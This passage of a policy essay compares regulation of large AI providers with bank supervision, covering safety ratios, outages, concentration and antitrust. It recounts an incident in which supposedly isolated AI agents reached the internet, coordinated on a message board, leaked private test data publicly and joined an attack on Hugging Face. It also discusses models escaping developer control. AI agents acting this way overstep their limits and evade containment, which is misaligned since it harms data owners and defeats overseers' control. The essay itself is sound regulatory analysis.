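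It's not clear what that price measures. On 30 November Anthropic said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and its shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors may have liked the caution, or they may have thought Anthropic's technology was more valuable because of rumours the weekend before that it had used AI to find ways to defeat encryption. One morning of trading isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

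Even a share price that fully reflected safety risks would include only the losses that fall on shareholders. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance each year of an accident that does $500 billion of damage, of which it would have to pay $20 billion. Its shareholders lose an average of $200 million a year, which takes about $4 billion off the company's value at a 5% discount rate. If the risk doubles, the shares should fall by another 0.4%, which is easy to miss among ordinary daily movements. Everyone else's expected loss rises from $4.8 billion a year to $9.6 billion.

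Anthropic's share-sale filing has the same limitation. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it contains little about risks to the public. That is fair, though the law requires such a filing to inform investors. The filing also suggests that the share price could mislead a regulator. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports Anthropic's warning that a serious incident at any frontier developer could affect it, so its shares might fall because of a rival's mistake. Anthropic also warned that extra safety testing could hurt its competitive position, so its shares might rise if it tested less.

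Insurance premiums could be a better signal for small, frequent losses, because insurers would see enough claims to learn from. Insurers may not quote a premium for the largest losses. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that a catastrophe could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise.

The lack of a market signal about AI providers' risk matters less than it seems, because that signal worked badly for banks. Before 2008, lenders charged giant banks very little extra interest for risk. A regulator of AI providers would have to find problems without waiting for markets to react, but bank supervisors should do that too.

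### Damage that no loan can reverse

A central bank can lend a solvent bank as much cash as it needs to survive a run. Mehta notes that governments have no equivalent once a harmful AI system has spread. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. But agents running another OpenAI model had already copied private test data into a public dataset, and deleting a public dataset doesn't delete the copies other people have made.

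Without a rescuer, prevention has to be much better. If emergency lending normally averts four fifths of the damage from a bank's troubles, then without it those troubles must be five times rarer to keep expected damage the same.

Governments could, however, create something like a central bank for outages. A public body could keep a reserve of chips, or pay for the right to borrow chips that laboratories use for research, and lend them to a provider while it repairs a failed data centre. The comparison with banks therefore holds for outages, but it fails for a model that is stolen or escapes its developer's control, because no emergency tool can replace good containment.

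### Months instead of years

Mehta observes that AI capabilities advance over weeks or a few quarters, while credit booms build up over years. The Hugging Face attack was faster still. An agent started the main message board on 8 July, more than 50 agents had joined within a few hours, and hundreds were attacking by the afternoon of 11 July. No schedule of inspections could keep up with that. But Silicon Valley Bank's depositors moved even faster, and bank supervisors have to set the rules beforehand because inspections can't stop a run either.

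Rules that are out of date when they take effect are a bigger problem. Mehta proposes a "Capability Surge Index" to track how fast ECAR is rising across the designated laboratories, along with results on dangerous-capability tests and standard tasks for agents. The regulator would have to respond publicly to the index but could decide not to tighten the rules, which is how bank regulators treat their measure of excess lending.

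Governments could also slow the companies down. Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much more powerful model to help build the next one. He also wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. But a voluntary promise is a weak basis for regulation, because company policy also changes quickly. Mowshowitz read the October filing as saying that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did, and a month later the company delayed its own training.

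An evaluator who already works at the company could test a model in ninety days, but designating a supplier in Britain takes about six months. Because companies change more slowly than their models, a regulator could designate the company once and apply its duties to each new model automatically. The tools used to regulate banks would then still be of some use, although the speed at which models change would make them harder to apply.

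### Where AI is easier than banking

AI providers have no depositors who can all demand their money back, so a false rumour can't ruin a sound provider in a day. A bank that loses half its depositors has to sell loans, probably at a loss, while an AI provider that loses half its customers loses revenue but has twice as many chips for each remaining customer. A provider's lenders could still refuse to renew their loans, but Anthropic, at least, has time to deal with that. According to Mowshowitz, it had $131 billion on hand in October, although it has promised to spend several times as much on computing power.

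A developer can copy a model's weights exactly. Money that a bank loses on bad loans is gone, but a provider that loses a data centre can run the same model in another one if it can find the chips. After an accident, investigators can also put a copy of the model through the same situation again and change one thing at a time, which they could not do after Lehman Brothers failed. However, thieves can also make exact copies of the weights.

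If an AI provider fails, customers that have already tested an alternative can switch to it at once. In 2008, by contrast, companies whose bank was in trouble often found that other banks were also lending less, because they had suffered similar losses. One AI provider's failure needn't weaken its rivals, which would want its customers. A regulator could therefore let an AI provider fail more readily than a large bank, as long as the rivals had enough chips to serve those customers and their models didn't share the flaw that caused the failure.

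### Would the ratios give false assurance?

Mehta accepts that the bank analogy breaks down over audits, market prices, speed and the lack of a rescuer, but replies that the plan transfers "Basel's function, not its form". Mehta also acknowledges that a critic could say the safety measures are estimates built on other estimates, and that ratios and tiers would look rigorous without the conditions that make them work for banks. Mehta answers that the measures are a starting point, and that pilot exercises would calibrate them or prove them wrong.

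The Hugging Face break-in is a useful test of that answer. ECAR multiplies training computation by autonomy and reach. The agents were supposed to have almost no reach, because OpenAI had isolated them. With invented values of 3 × 10²⁶ for computation, 0.9 for autonomy and 0.02 for reach, ECAR is 5.4 × 10²⁴, about a tenth of the threshold for Mehta's strictest tier. If internet access raised the agents' reach to 0.25, ECAR would be 6.75 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. Mehta would recalculate the score whenever a model's reach changed, but OpenAI didn't understand how far the agents could reach until after the attack, so the score would have stayed reassuringly low, based on the mistaken belief that the isolation worked.

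Mehta's reporting system is a part of the bank model that does carry over, and it doesn't need a ratio. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who led the response to a related security incident on 5 July didn't know about the board. Under Mehta's plan, the laboratory would report such signs to a government coordinator, who would pass them to specialists outside the company. Someone might then have had about six weeks to act before the attack.

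Bank ratios also give false assurance, as Credit Suisse's did. But the Federal Reserve could use past losses to estimate how much safer extra capital makes a bank. Mehta's exercises mostly test how quickly people notice an incident and respond, so they wouldn't provide similar evidence for the safety measures. They could show that a response plan is bad, but not whether a model with a low score is more likely to cause trouble.

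Records of real incidents could show whether the scores predict losses of control. Suppose a regulator had scores for all the models involved in 80 such incidents, and the lower-scoring half of the models did half the work. If the scores predicted nothing, that half should account for about 40 incidents. If it accounted for 60, the odds of that happening by chance would be less than one in 100,000, assuming the incidents were independent. Many wouldn't be, since agents copy each other, so the real evidence would be weaker, though still better than anything available now. A regulator could collect it only if laboratories had to report every incident.

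Until someone does this, regulators should treat a good score like a good result on a behavioural test and not relax any rules because of it. This has a political drawback, because Mehta expects rules that visibly relax in quiet periods to be more likely to survive a change of government. Regulators could instead drop a particular duty once incident records show that it does no good.

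## Are a few supervised providers safer than many?

Regulators can inspect a few providers more closely than many, but each failure hurts more people when there are only a few. Economists have disagreed about the same trade-off in banking for decades. For AI, the answer depends on the risk. Several independent providers protect better against outages, but theft and loss of control are easier to prevent when there are fewer.

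### Does competition make banks reckless?

American deposit insurance worked well for most of its first fifty years but ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) blamed growing competition. A bank with few rivals can expect good profits for many years, and it loses them if it fails. Economists call the value of those future profits the bank's charter value, after the licence that lets it operate. Keeley argued that competition had reduced charter values, so banks had less to lose and took more risk with less capital.

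The earlier bet, with an equal chance of gaining or losing 5, was worth 1.5 to the owners of a bank with capital of 2. If the bank also has a charter value of 4, failure costs them 6 and the bet is worth −0.5. If competition cuts the charter value to 1, the bet is worth 1 and they will want it again.

Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, replied that a bank with few rivals can also charge borrowers more, which gives them a reason to gamble. Suppose a company borrows 100 and can choose between two projects. One returns 112 for certain, and the other returns 113 nine times out of ten and 80 otherwise. If the company owes the bank 102, the certain project leaves it with 10 and the gamble with 9.9 on average. If it owes 108, the certain project leaves it with 4 and the gamble with 4.5 on average, so it gambles, and one such loan in ten goes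 bad.

The bank might accept this, because it still collects 105.2 on average after the bad loans, instead of 102. The extra income also helps it absorb losses, so we can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger. Boyd and de Nicoló called the evidence "mixed". In an earlier version, *Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited* (2003), they complained that the older theory had turned regulators against competition and encouraged mergers as a cure for instability.

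### What 47 banking crises suggest

*Bank Concentration and Fragility* (Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine, 2006) compared 69 countries between 1980 and 1997, when they had 47 systemic banking crises. It measured concentration as the share of a country's bank assets held by its three largest banks, which averaged 72%. Crises were less likely in more concentrated systems, even after allowing for economic growth, inflation and other influences. Where the three banks' share was 21 percentage points higher, the yearly chance of a crisis, which averaged 4%, tended to be about one percentage point lower.

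Crises can change how many banks a country has, so Beck and colleagues also used concentration at the start of the period. The result held, although only 20 crises were left to test it on.

The same study found that crises were more common in countries with higher barriers to new banks. By its estimates, the odds of a crisis were about 2.6 times as high in a country that rejected half of all applications to open a bank as in one that rejected none. NBER's *Bank Concentration and Crises* (2004), a summary of related work by the same economists, concludes that high profits can't be what makes concentrated systems stable, because keeping rivals out should then have made crises less likely. It suggests that the stability probably comes from larger banks being better diversified or easier to monitor.

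The safety that banks gain from diversification doesn't carry over well to AI. A bank that lends in many regions can survive a bad harvest in one of them, but a provider that serves many regions with one model will make the same errors in all of them.

Easier monitoring seems a more promising argument for a systemic-provider regime, but having few firms to supervise may not be enough to make supervision work. Beck and colleagues found no sign that stricter capital rules or other official regulations made crises less likely. This is weak evidence, since their data on regulation came from a 1999 survey, after the crises had happened.

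The years covered may also make concentrated banking systems look safer than they are. Ireland, Cyprus, Greece and the Netherlands all had three-bank shares above 70% and no systemic crisis in the sample, but all four had serious banking crises after 2007.

### Canada in 2008 and America in the 1930s

Defenders of large banks often point to Canada. Boone and Johnson, in *The Canadian Banking Fallacy*, dispute the argument but accept the basic facts: Canada has five big banks, none needed an explicit bailout in 2008, and no Canadian bank collapsed even in the Great Depression. The banks did have government support, however, because a state agency insured a large share of Canadian mortgages and bought some of them from the banks during the crisis. Canadian banking also wasn't especially concentrated in Beck and colleagues' data, where the three largest banks held 58% of assets, well below the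 average.

The United States had the opposite structure in 1929, with about 24,000 banks and similar institutions. Only about 14,000 were left by March 1933, according to Richardson. White (1984), in *A Reinterpretation of the Banking Crisis of 1930*, explains that laws against opening branches had created thousands of small banks with poorly diversified loans. When farming did badly, banks in many farming counties had the same kind of bad loans.

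Many of them also depended on the same larger "correspondent" banks, which typically held some of their reserves and collected cheques for them. Richardson (2007) found that these networks collapsed in November 1930 and set off panics. White puts more weight on bad loans, because the banks that failed in 1930 resembled those that had failed in earlier years without a shortage of cash. On either account, having thousands of separate owners didn't make the banks independent of one another. Thousands of AI products are similarly connected when they run on a few companies' models.

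### The case against relying on a few developers

The best-known argument against restricting powerful AI to a few firms is in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences, export controls and bans on open-weight models.

Their main objection is that these policies create single points of failure. When many products rely on one model, they write, "vulnerabilities in this model can be exploited across all applications". They compare this to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A defence that depends on keeping a model secret also fails completely if someone leaks the model. And if only a few companies can build the best models, only those companies' researchers have the access that safety research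 needs.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means limiting damage wherever it comes from. They would set up early warning systems, require companies to report incidents and help defenders adopt AI. They would also promote competition, including open models, and spread oversight among several regulators.

They admit that these last measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they would pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course. They also accept that governments could monitor a handful of developers, and that nonproliferation might be necessary if superintelligence were coming.

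That concession matters more to someone who expects models to become much more dangerous. A government can place inspectors inside five developers, make them guard their model weights, and order one of them to stop. It can also allow more developers later if the danger turns out to be small, but it can't recall the copies of a widely released model if the danger turns out to be large.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions would only briefly delay the spread of AI capabilities. They are responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers justify stopping companies from selling some products. Their reasons are that open models lag the best closed ones by only a few months, and that AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium in nuclear weapons. They conclude that governments should spend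 most of their effort preparing for everyone to have these capabilities.

That seems right for most capabilities, but a few months could be very useful if hospitals and power companies spend them repairing software that a new model can break into. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that tests before release could give defenders time to prepare. Advanced chips are more of a bottleneck than they acknowledge, since the leading chip designers all rely on one manufacturer. Restricting chips works less well once a model is public, because running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did.

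### Four providers or forty

Both sides can be right because they have different failures in mind. Imagine a country with either 4 or 40 equally large providers. Each has a 1% chance every year of a long outage and a separate 1% chance of losing control of a dangerous model, through theft or escape. If the providers fail independently, the risks are:

| Chance in a given year | 4 providers | 40 providers |
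|---|---|---|
| At least a quarter of customers lose service | 3.9% | Practically never |
| At least one dangerous model gets loose | 3.9% | 33% |

Whether there are four providers or 40, any one customer has the same 1% risk of an outage, but with 40, the others can more easily take in the customers of one that fails. A dangerous model that escapes its provider's control could hurt everyone, whoever built it, so 40 providers would be as safe as four only if each were about a tenth as likely to lose control of a model. A regulator with 100 inspectors could assign 25 to each of four providers, but only two or three to each of 40.

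However, few of the 40 would need dangerous models. A hospital supplier that runs an older, well-tested model gives customers more choice without adding much risk of a catastrophe. A country could therefore closely supervise a few frontier developers and still have many ordinary providers. This wouldn't satisfy someone who wants the most capable models to be open, but it avoids much of the conflict.

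Having more sellers also helps only if their models are different. If all 40 build on one base model, they fail together, like the hospitals that shared one AI system in the earlier example. Even models from different companies often make the same mistakes. To judge a market's safety, a regulator should therefore count base models with different weaknesses and the data centres they run in, rather than brands.

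### Would designation entrench the largest companies?

A systemic-provider regime doesn't have to limit who can build AI, so many of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections don't apply to it directly. In their 2026 essay, they call an intervention more extraordinary if it acts before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. If the legislature passes it, a duty to keep a tested backup does none of these, because outages already happen and the provider would be preparing for its own failures. A ban on releasing a model that criminals might misuse is harder to justify by these tests.

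Such a regime could make concentration more tolerable, because spare chips and tested backups give customers some of the protection that extra providers would. But it could also make concentration permanent, even though the largest companies would bear the heaviest duties.

A threshold for designation can discourage a challenger from growing. Suppose a developer earns $500 million a year on revenue of $5 billion, and designation would cost it $300 million a year. If it crosses the threshold and its profit margin before that cost stays the same, it would need $8 billion in revenue to earn what it did before. Duties that rise in steps, as G-SIB surcharges do, would reduce this problem.

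Official status could also attract customers. A hospital manager who has to name a backup supplier is unlikely to get into trouble for choosing one that the government supervises. Britain bars suppliers from presenting designation as official approval, but a cautious manager could still draw that conclusion. If a designated company can also borrow more cheaply because lenders expect a rescue, smaller rivals are at a further disadvantage.

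The regulator may also come to depend on the firms it oversees. If only five companies train the most capable models, most people who understand those models have worked for one of them or might want to. Leicht expects leading companies to try to "kick away the ladder" so that others can't catch up. He accepts government help for the whole industry, such as faster permits for data centres, but worries when a company seeks special treatment over its competitors. By that standard, a regulator could reasonably require a provider to have access to a second data centre, but requiring it to own one would favour Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

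Regulators can be captured without being corrupt. De Nicolo and Boyd thought bank regulators had favoured mergers because they sincerely believed competition was dangerous. An AI regulator that judges itself only by how many outages it prevents could make the same mistake, so a separate competition authority should decide whether AI providers can merge.

### Could a government use the list to apply pressure?

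A government can more easily influence what most people can ask an AI if there are only five important providers and it already supervises all of them. It might not even need to issue an order, because a provider waiting for approval of its backup plan may agree to an unrelated request to keep its regulator friendly.

Kapoor and Narayanan worry that controls on releasing models would give governments lasting power over what people can build and publish. One example they give of such control is the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. They also recall that the government once treated encryption software as a weapon and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who released some. Courts and later officials removed those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

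However, the government can already pressure AI companies without a systemic-provider regime, as it did in June with its order against Anthropic's best models. A law that listed the regulator's powers and let providers appeal could give them more protection than they have under export controls, but only if it also stopped officials from using export controls to bypass it.

Mehta proposes several safeguards. Duties would depend on a developer's capabilities and reach, so small and open-source projects would avoid most of them. The groups that handle safety reports would be independent of the laboratories that submit them. Some laboratory staff would serve in these groups in rotation but step aside from cases involving their employers. A standard reporting form, reviewed at least once a year, would spare laboratories from disclosing trade secrets.

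These measures deal with capture better than with coercion. To limit coercion, the law should also forbid the regulator from ordering changes to a model's political or religious answers, and require it to publish its orders, after a delay if secrecy is essential. Narayanan and Kapoor would have several regulators, possibly in competition, so that no single office controls everything. Mehta describes a proposal by Hadfield and Clark for licensed private regulators that compete to oversee developers. Competition might make regulators quicker and more expert, but a regulator that developers can choose has a reason to be lenient, as credit rating agencies did before 2008.

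### Changing the market instead

Governments could also try to make the industry less concentrated. How much they can do so depends partly on whether AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Some economists think it might be, because models cost a lot to train but little to run, and companies with more users collect more data to improve their models. Goldstein and Salib (2026) reject this view in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. Businesses' spending on models tends to support them, since Anthropic overtook OpenAI within a few years. Their case looks harder to make for advanced chips.

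The main alternatives would help with different failures:

| | A provider goes offline | Models share a flaw | A dangerous model has to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break up large providers | Helps if each part has its own chips | No help at first | More companies to supervise |
| Separate cloud and model businesses | Helps a little | No help | Little change |
| Make it easier to switch providers | Helps if rivals have spare chips | Helps only if the new model is different | Helps, because customers can leave |
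| Promote open-weight models | Helps customers who have chips | No help if most choose the same model | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Build public computing | Helps by adding spare chips | No help by itself | Little change |

A break-up would do little at first. If a court split a developer in two, both halves would start with the same models, and therefore the same flaws, and each would have less computing power to develop something different. Antitrust cases are also slow. *Too little, too late* (Baer and Wheeler, 2026) argues that enforcement after the fact can't keep up with technology markets.

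Supporters of separating cloud and model businesses have a banking precedent in the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which kept ordinary banks apart from investment banks. Ramzanali wants a "Glass-Steagall for AI". A more limited version would make cloud companies give up their stakes in developers. Tech Policy Press's *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* supports this, citing a 2025 staff report from the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator. The report describes deals in which cloud companies invest in the developers that rent their computing power. These deals tie the developers to the firms they might otherwise displace.

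Separating cloud companies from AI developers would matter most in a chip shortage. A cloud company that also sells its own model, or owns part of a developer, has a reason to give that model chips first. But a developer without a rich parent or partner is more likely to run out of money, so separation could reduce conflicts of interest and increase bankruptcies. A simpler rule would require cloud companies to put hospitals and other essential users first when chips are scarce, and otherwise to treat all developers alike.

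Making it easier to switch providers is probably the best place to start, because it's useful whether the market ends up with 4 providers or 40, and regulators don't first have to decide how many there should be or how dangerous AI will become. They could require providers to let customers export their data, instructions and records in a common format, and to give several months' notice before retiring a model. Customers would still have to test the replacement, and rivals would still need enough chips to serve them.

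### How a bust could leave fewer providers

The AI market may become more concentrated even if the government does nothing. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that dominant firms could absorb their rivals after a railway-style bust, unless regulators act first. Many American railways went bankrupt in the 1890s, and financiers combined a number of them into a few large systems. The track survived, but customers had fewer companies to choose from.

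The large cloud companies would be well placed to do the same. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that they can absorb short-term losses on AI and come out ahead in the long run. In a bust, they could buy data centres and developers when few others had cash. Officials might welcome the sales, as Swiss officials did when UBS bought Credit Suisse. A systemic-provider regime could make such sales more likely if it let only designated companies take over essential customers.

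AI has one advantage here over railways and banks, because a court could license a failed developer's weights to several buyers and let customers choose among them, whereas a stretch of track or a loan can have only one owner. Creditors would probably get less than from an exclusive sale, since a buyer pays more to keep rivals out, so a government that wanted several competing providers might have to make up the difference. Each extra copy of the weights would also need guarding, so shared licensing would suit an ordinary model much better than a dangerous one.
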